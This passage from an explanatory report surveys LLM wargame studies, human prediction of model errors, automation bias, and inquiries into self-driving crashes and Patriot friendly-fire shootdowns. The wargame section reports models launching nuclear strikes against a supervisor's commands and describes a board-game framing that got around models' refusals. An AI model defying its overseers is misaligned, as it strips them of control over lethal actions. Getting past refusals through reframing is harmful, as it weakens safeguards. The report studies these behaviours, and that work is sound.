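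The models' answers often varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of crisis prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek mixed the two on 42% of prompts and Gemini on 13%. If DeepSeek recommended a nuclear threat, an adviser who asked only once could not know whether it would do so again. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

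The country being advised also made a large difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap is not necessarily a mistake, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option had smaller effects, at most 8.3 percentage points.

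Switching languages can have a much larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that could not retaliate. In a version where the nuclear power was certain to win without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended launching in 12 of 30 runs in English, but in none of 30 in Japanese.

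Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English apparently more than doubled the original rate, although it didn't mention strategy. Four other models launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and scenario. The prompt left out civilians and ethics and guaranteed that a launch would win, so these rates don't estimate how often the models would recommend a strike in a realistic crisis.

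### Strikes on civilian targets

Escalation scores don't measure the difference between bombing an airbase and bombing a hospital. Drinkall adapted the design of Rivera and colleagues to measure it. One model played six countries in an air war for 14 turns, and each country chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on "dual-use" targets, such as power stations, which an army may lawfully attack only under certain conditions.

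Drinkall counted the civilian and dual-use strikes in each of 30 runs per model. Each of these strikes also had an expected civilian death toll, averaged from three real attacks. The toll was 5 for a bridge on a supply route, for example, and 210 for a hospital.

| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
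| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

In each run, six countries each choose three actions per turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices. All three models mostly avoided civilian strikes, choosing far fewer than the roughly 42 that random choice would produce. But that is still not good enough, because the laws of war ban all deliberate attacks on civilian objects.

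Gemini's 27 civilian strikes all came from about five of its 30 runs, and Llama's 104 came from about 20. Both models averaged around five such strikes in each run that had any, so Gemini's total was lower because fewer of its runs had them. A tester who ran Gemini five times would have about a 40% chance of seeing no civilian strikes. The strikes may cluster because each turn's summary feeds into the next, so one attack could prompt retaliation.

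Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike also rose during the runs, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates rest on very few historical cases and are useful mainly for comparing models. Drinkall also notes that strikes made up half the menu of actions, which may have encouraged aggression. The number of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount only between Llama and Gemini.

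### Instructing models to show restraint

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can control escalation with simple instructions. They tested this by running a version of the Rivera game ten times under each condition. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be harder to restrain than larger models.

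| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
| Write down how to balance goals and risks | 4.61 |
| Lower temperature (less random output) | 3.33 |
| Write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 |

A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. As with Jo's car wash question, extra information helped less than making the model write out its reasoning first. The ten games with the de-escalation instruction also had no nuclear attacks, compared with about six in the ten original games. If those six came from only one or two games, though, this would be weak evidence that the instruction prevents nuclear attacks.

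The test supports the claim that instructions can make a model less aggressive on average. But even with the best instruction, escalation scores rose during the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations still achieved their goals, so they can't say whether restraint made those goals harder to achieve. A model that never recommends force could also give bad advice to a country under attack.

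Training can encourage restraint too, which would explain why GPT-4-Base escalated most. Payne thinks training on human ratings also made GPT-5.2 cautious, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override this caution. Explicit orders may not be enough to restrain models either. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments on 12 models by Xu and colleagues (2025, not the group that compared human and machine vision), in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

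### From the game to real advice

Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between language models provide data only about language models. This is a good objection to using models as substitutes for leaders. It matters less to someone who wants to know what advice a model would give, since that person needs data about the model.

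One suggested reason that models escalate is their training data. Classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the same bias could affect a model's advice outside war games.

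Touchent's experiment provides direct evidence that models behave differently when they are not playing a game. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a strike, so Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a board game. The high launch rates therefore come from a framing that got around those refusals. But a military planner might get around them the same way without meaning to, since planners also run wargames.

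Human players also know that nobody will die. Lamparth and colleagues compared how experts and models play a game, and neither result shows what the same experts would recommend in a real crisis. Nobody can check the simulations against real decisions by these models, because there is no set of such decisions with known consequences.

Fixed menus of answers also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 19% of answers to crisis questions and 39% of answers to other questions. In those answers, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to one. A real adviser could also ask for more information, which the menus did not allow.

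The rates in these studies are poor predictions of how often a model would recommend an attack in practice, because they depend on the rules and menus, and none of the studies tested models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra. The instability is more likely to carry over to practice, because real users will also ask only once, word their questions differently and work in different languages. Its effect would depend on what people do with the advice, which none of these experiments measured. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers to the same scenarios and testing each finished system separately, since its instructions, documents and tools may change what the model recommends.

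## Whether people can foresee and catch a machine's errors

A supervisor can prevent harm by keeping a machine away from cases it is likely to get wrong, or by rejecting its wrong outputs. Those cases are harder to foresee when the machine fails in different situations than people do. An officer may double-check the software at dusk, when people struggle to identify vehicles, but accept its output without checking for a clear midday image in which it has mistaken a tractor for a rocket launcher.

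### How people generalise from a few answers

Nobody can try a language model on every question, so users try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) represent these guesses with a human generalisation function, b(x | x′, f), which is the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′.

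A more capable model can make more mistakes in use, because people decide what to trust it with by generalizing from what they have seen it do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People who understand the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will make no mistakes. People who see the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all mathematics. If the three kinds of problem are equally common, it will get a third of them wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

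Vafa and colleagues measured the function by collecting 18,972 examples from online participants, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict these beliefs, and compared its predictions with the answers of eight larger models.

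When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. The researchers then weighted errors so heavily that a person should use a model only when at least 99% sure its answer would be right. Under that weighting, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379.

That ranking is weak evidence against GPT-4, since the best score at the 99% level was only 0.392 and the comparison used 500 pairs of questions and estimated beliefs. The low scores of all eight models are more informative. At this level the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong, and on average they gave those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. Someone who gave every answer a 62% chance of being right, without reading the question, would have scored about the same.

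### Easy questions are not a safe region

A cautious user might try to avoid errors by giving a model only easy questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this works for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. The researchers rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on human expectations of what share of people would fail it.

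On average, the models got fewer answers right on items that people considered harder, so human ideas of difficulty were a useful guide. But errors rarely disappeared even on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Science was an exception, as GPT-4 was almost perfect there up to medium difficulty.

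The errors also became harder to notice. Early models often failed to give an answer at all, while models trained to follow instructions more often gave a plausible wrong one. In a second experiment, people judging the models' answers frequently accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as hard. They were reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check quickly. Most participants were not experts, so a specialist might have caught more errors. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors from the people judging an answer.

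### Newer models

Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length or use other software, and these models now dominate. In Kelly and colleagues' tests of newer models, the categories that people found harder tended to be easier for the models.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found nearly the opposite. On questions about everyday cause and effect, people were right 71% of the time, and the best open model did about as well. Its accuracy across categories correlated with people's at 0.89, and minor changes of wording caused both to fail. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the conflict, since Kelly and colleagues tested a much wider mix of skills. People's sense of difficulty may therefore predict a machine's errors well within one kind of reasoning but poorly across several.

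Experts can judge better than a model how likely its predictions are to be right. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on predicting the results of scientific experiments. Experts' ratings of each prediction's difficulty and feasibility tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) likewise found models' ratings of their own skill comparatively unreliable. It also found that success at predicting one fact from a dataset often did not carry over to predicting another from the same dataset, so a supervisor has to check each kind of prediction separately.

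People may not treat strange errors, such as failures on easy tasks, as a warning. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Their average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by about one cent more than errors on complex ones, but the difference was not significant.

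Both patterns of error were easy to spot, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine unlike them if they can learn where it fails. A calculator is an extreme case, since nobody is surprised that it can't hold a conversation. If this is right, a machine's differences from people are most dangerous when they are also irregular. However, the study measured small bets on diagrams, and people may be less tolerant of odd errors when lives are at stake.

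### Predicting errors with software

Another program might be able to predict a model's errors even if people can't. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores a language model together with an "assessor", a program that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 simple assessors for each of 41 models to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. They measured how often an assessor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Most assessors scored only slightly higher, and the best reached about 0.7.

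The benchmark's main measure is the predictably valid region, the share of questions on which a user can accept the model's answers while keeping errors below a chosen limit. Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its assessor can pick out 200 answers of which at most 10 are wrong. The region at 95% accuracy is then 20%. In the experiment, the most accurate model was right about 75% of the time. The best pairs of model and assessor had a large region at 80% accuracy, but it was much smaller at 90%, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair. The region was also smaller on a set of questions unlike those used to train the assessors.

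These assessors used only the wording of the question, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. An assessor that also examined a model's internal workings might do better. For comparison, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people barely beat guessing when they predicted whether GPT-4 would answer correctly.

### Accepting wrong advice

A supervisor who fails to foresee an error may still catch it when the machine makes a recommendation, but automation bias makes this less likely. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had to judge by features such as the shape of its tail, some of which the researchers had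 partly or completely hidden. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time when an algorithm gave them advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

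But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds without a time limit, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can hardly do a task themselves have good reason to take advice, so the curve measures reliance on AI more than automation bias. Accuracy is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of relevant changes that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

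Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for differences such as sex, practice scores and background in AI, they estimate that cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public.

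Both figures probably understate how often wrong advice made people abandon a right answer. Judging by the number of trials, the researchers seem to have included cases in which the advice repeated a participant's own mistake, so the participant had no right answer to abandon. Their finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials is hard to interpret for the same reason. In many of those trials, the participant had probably kept a right answer that the algorithm had confirmed.

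The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The comparable public changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the experiment can't establish that, and the two surveys were three years apart.

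An operator in combat may do worse than these cadets. About half the advice in the experiment was wrong, whereas an army would presumably field only a system that was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a related mechanism mathematically, in which people who overestimate an AI put in less effort and oversight. The experiment also didn't test cases where a system gives no warning, for example because it has failed to detect civilians near a target.

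### When a person and a machine do better together

Divergence can also help, because a person who makes different errors from the machine can correct some of the machine's. Suppose a person and a machine classify the same 1,000 vehicles as civilian or military and, like the two observers in the earlier example, each get 100 wrong. How many errors remain after they combine their answers depends on how many they share and how they settle disagreements.

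| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| They disagree | 180 | 90 |
| Errors left if a coin toss settles disagreements | 100 | 100 |
| Errors left if they settle 80% of disagreements correctly | 46 | 73 |

If a person and a machine settle their disagreements with a coin toss, the pair does no better than either alone, however different their errors are. To do better, they need some way to tell which of them is more likely to be right, such as how confident each is.

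The person and the machine also need similar accuracy. If the machine made only 10 errors and the person still made 100, and their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about one vehicle and disagree about 108. Settling 80% of these disagreements correctly would leave about 23 errors, more than twice as many as the machine would make alone.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) found these conditions in real data. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks classify 4,800 noisy pictures, and the people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They then used a statistical model to combine the answers in pairs. The estimated correlation between a person's and a network's underlying confidence in each label was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks.

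Pairs of a person and a network were often more accurate than two people or two networks, even when one partner was somewhat less accurate than the other. The advantage could disappear if the gap in accuracy was too large, as with the weakest network. Confidence mattered most on the noisiest pictures. On those, mixed pairs reached 74.8% accuracy when the statistical model used both partners' confidence and corrected for their typical errors, compared with 63.6% when it used only their answers.

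These networks are old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer systems. Different models can also make the same errors, as they did on SaliTrap. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

Many experiments on AI advice do not show "complementarity", which *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* defines as a person with AI advice doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The paper points out that in many studies people improved mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were, so they could have done as well by always accepting its advice.

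Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study also never saw the networks' answers, so those answers couldn't bias them. An army could copy this by having a person judge each target before the software shows its answer. It could then attack only when both classify the target as military. With 1,000 civilian vehicles and the error rates in the table, the army would wrongly attack 10 if the person's and the software's errors were independent and 55 if they were correlated, but it would also miss more real targets.

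The person would provide less of this protection if they saw the machine's answer first. With independent errors, there are 90 civilian vehicles that only the machine would misjudge. If the person deferred to it on a fifth of them, the number of wrong attacks would rise from 10 to 28.

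## Inquiries into road accidents

Self-driving cars record what their sensors detect, how their software interprets it and what the car does next. After a serious crash, investigators can use these records to trace an error to within a fraction of a second.

Driving software usually works in stages. Perception detects and labels objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning sets the car's path and speed. A human supervisor, in the car or at a remote centre, is meant to catch any remaining errors. Learned models do much of the perception and prediction, but engineers write many of the rules that connect the stages. In the two best-documented crashes, those rules contributed at least as much as the models did.

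### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, about 115 metres from the nearest crossing. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

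The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 107 metres ahead and already in the road. The system kept detecting her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
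| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Along that lane, or staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong labels would have done less harm if the software had kept track of the pedestrian's movement. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to follow its lane. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or move along the lane like other traffic, when she was walking across it.

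Uber had also not designed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crossing. The system could still have predicted the woman's path from her speed, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be fully in the car's lane, and steering around her was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

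After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and planned to slow down gradually. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The time lost to bad predictions mattered more than the delay, and removing the delay alone might not have saved her. The car had about 22 metres left, and Uber had limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. Even if the car had started braking immediately, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

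### What an attentive driver would have done

A driver might also have been unsure at first whether the shape ahead was a cyclist or a pedestrian, but people don't lose track of where something is going when they change their minds about what it is. The system therefore differed most clearly from human judgement in how it predicted movement. A laboratory test that scores labels on single pictures would miss this failure, because much of the harm came from labels that kept changing.

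Four days after the crash, police repeated the scene in the same lighting. An officer driving the Volvo at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer knew what to look for, so the distance overstates how early an ordinary driver would have noticed her. NTSB investigators estimated more cautiously that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and avoid the crash.

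The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

### Whether Uber could have foreseen it

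Uber had good reason to expect people to cross the road away from crossings, although nobody could have predicted that exact sequence of labels. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber also used motorised dummies to train its operators for this hazard, which its software could not properly handle.

Uber could also have foreseen that an operator might stop watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it checked infrequently. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators in each car to one.

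The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre tested a real car with a dummy and also found that the system would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

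After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the braking delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed these faults, but weak evidence about faults nobody had found.

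### Driver-assistance systems

Drivers also rely too much on automation in cars sold to the public. NTSB investigators found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation helped cause crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both cars had systems that could steer and respond to slowing traffic but needed constant supervision. After the Williston crash, the agency asked six manufacturers to find better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention and alert them.

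The NTSB points out that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails. A better driving system may therefore make its supervisor less useful, at least until it needs no supervisor. This is hard to fix by telling drivers to concentrate. Uber's operator had completed three weeks of training and 73 trips over the route in automated mode.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis. On the night of 2 October 2023, another car threw a woman into the path of one of these taxis in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. She was seriously injured.

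Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) used the same report to reconstruct the events independently in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and recommended assuming that the report presents Cruise as favourably as possible.

The woman had started to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The taxi correctly labelled and tracked her as she crossed its lane. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during those 2.6 seconds, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way before the taxi arrived. The prediction was correct, but she then stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan was approaching.

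About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, it predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding. The planning software checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own, not how a collision between them might affect the taxi's lane. The Nissan hit her 1.9 seconds later, at about 22 mph.

The taxi then tracked her only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact. About half a second later, the taxi detected something unidentified in its way and sent a braking command, but it hit her at 18.6 mph.

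### Whether the taxi could have avoided her

Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman read Exponent's calculations as showing that the taxi could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then about 6.6 metres away and the taxi was doing 18.4 mph. Stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 5.2 m/s² if the brakes work instantly, or 7.5 m/s² if they take a quarter of a second to respond. A car can usually brake that hard on a dry road, but the taxi would have had almost no margin for error.

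Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, citing research that drivers take about two to three seconds to respond to unexpected hazards at night. It also thought many drivers would not predict the first collision or foresee that it would throw her into their lane. Koopman points out that some drivers would have braked or swerved on seeing the danger in the next lane. Both views are plausible because drivers vary, and the taxi's behaviour up to this point was not clearly outside the range of what human drivers might do.

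### The decision to pull over

The taxi's next actions were clearly outside that range. It stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and began to move again about a twentieth of a second later, with her underneath. Exponent itself concluded that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The software had detected the collision but got its location wrong. Just before impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only the woman's raised leg. Using this poor tracking data, the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. Cruise had designed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but to pull over after a side collision.

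The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but a map error that mislabelled the edge of the lane kept the software from recognising this. The taxi reached 7.7 mph before the woman's body disturbed the rotation of its wheels enough to trigger another stop. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not label or track them.

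Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it had already made the most dangerous decision, to pull over, without supervision. The system worked as built, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. As in Perrow's account of normal accidents, several small problems combined before anyone could intervene.

### Whether Cruise could have foreseen it

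Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The rarity of such crashes partly supports their view. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the company's collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about five million miles by then. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was only about 5% to 39%, so more road testing could easily have missed the problem.

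Cruise's engineers needed only to ask whether someone might be under the car after any collision with a pedestrian, not to foresee a woman tumbling over a Nissan. The company's collision software already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. It could have kept the car still after hitting any such object until a remote worker had checked. However, stopped taxis block traffic and emergency vehicles, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier blockages may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly.

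Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and said that with the update the taxi would have stayed where it was. This claim cannot be confirmed from public records. Cruise had closed by January 2025, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

### Waymo and school buses

Some of these failures recur. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a driverless Waymo taxi going around a stopped school bus, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator it had recorded 19 similar violations since the start of the school year.

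In a letter on 5 November, Waymo told the district that it had updated its software. Five of the 19 violations happened after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that on 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school.

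Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December, which in practice meant another software update. It said recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The update did not stop the violations, a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026). The district had counted 20 by 11 December and 23 by 23 January, when the NTSB opened its own investigation. Three more in six weeks is a slower rate than in the autumn, but those weeks included the winter holidays, and the numbers are too small to show whether the update helped.

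It is less clear which stage failed. NHTSA said the Atlanta taxi "failed to remain stopped", which suggests that it stopped and then drove on. If so, it may have detected the bus but misjudged whether it had to keep waiting. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026.

This was the easiest of the three failures to foresee. Stopping for a school bus with flashing lights is a basic traffic rule in the United States, and buses follow regular routes at regular times. In 2018, Uber was already telling its operators to record unusual events on the road, and the NTSB's report on Tempe gives a stopped school bus as an example. Waymo knew about the specific problem by November at the latest, and its first fix did not work. A developer fixing a known failure needs evidence that the fix works in the situations that caused the failure, which good performance elsewhere can't provide.

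### From single cases to rates

An inquiry may explain a failure well, but it can't show how often such failures happen, since investigators usually choose a case because someone was hurt or a video became public. The Austin violations became known because the buses carried cameras, and a city without bus cameras might have had just as many.

Counts of past incidents can also give little warning of the next one. NTSB investigators found that Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves before the Tempe crash. Another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of these, and the Uber car had not hit a pedestrian in any of them. A manager who looked only at this list would have worried about rear-end collisions rather than pedestrians.

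NHTSA analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five involved a collision and three an injury, and the Cruise car had taken avoiding action in all five collisions. Judging whether Cruise cars were more dangerous than human drivers would also require the distance driven and a comparable human rate. In Austin, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of school bus violations that the school district recorded, but they also far outnumbered self-driving cars on the road.

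Crash reports can be incomplete. Koopman notes that Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash, due one day and ten days afterwards, did not mention that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. Anyone who relied on them would have counted one collision and missed the taxi's worst decision. Cruise and NHTSA later agreed to a consent order, which is a binding settlement.

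## Inquiries into military strikes and friendly fire

Armies investigate their mistakes much as road-safety agencies investigate crashes, but they also decide how much the public learns. Britain and the United States published a fair amount about two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003. The US military has published very little about later strikes that reportedly involved machine-learning systems, so public information about them comes mostly from journalists, survivors and unnamed officials.

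### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

A Patriot battery hit the Tornado on the night of 22–23 March 2003 as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software compared an object's flight path and other characteristics with fixed criteria. Because engineers had written the criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, they were broad enough that a descending aircraft could meet them. The battery also sent a coded radio query,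 which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If the label was right, the missile was heading for their radar, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

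On 2 April another battery shot down the F/A-18 after it falsely detected a ballistic missile. Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The launchers had been on standby since the loss of the Tornado, to prevent another mistake. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered them to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

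Neither shootdown involved machine learning. The Patriot classified targets using rules that engineers had written by hand, and someone who studied those rules could have predicted that a descending aircraft with a dead transponder might match them. The cases therefore provide no evidence about the odd errors of neural networks, but they are good evidence of how people treat a machine's label when they have little time and believe they are under attack.

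The Pentagon advisory board that reviewed the Patriot's performance found that operators had learned to trust the software, and that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq in 2003, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Crews therefore could not safely assume that a missile label was right.

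Disputes over whether to blame the machine or its crew long predate machine learning. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, treats this as a case of automation bias, writing that the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon and the crew fired despite contradictory data. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. The US Navy's inquiry fits O'Connor's account better, since it found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending.

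### How Maven works

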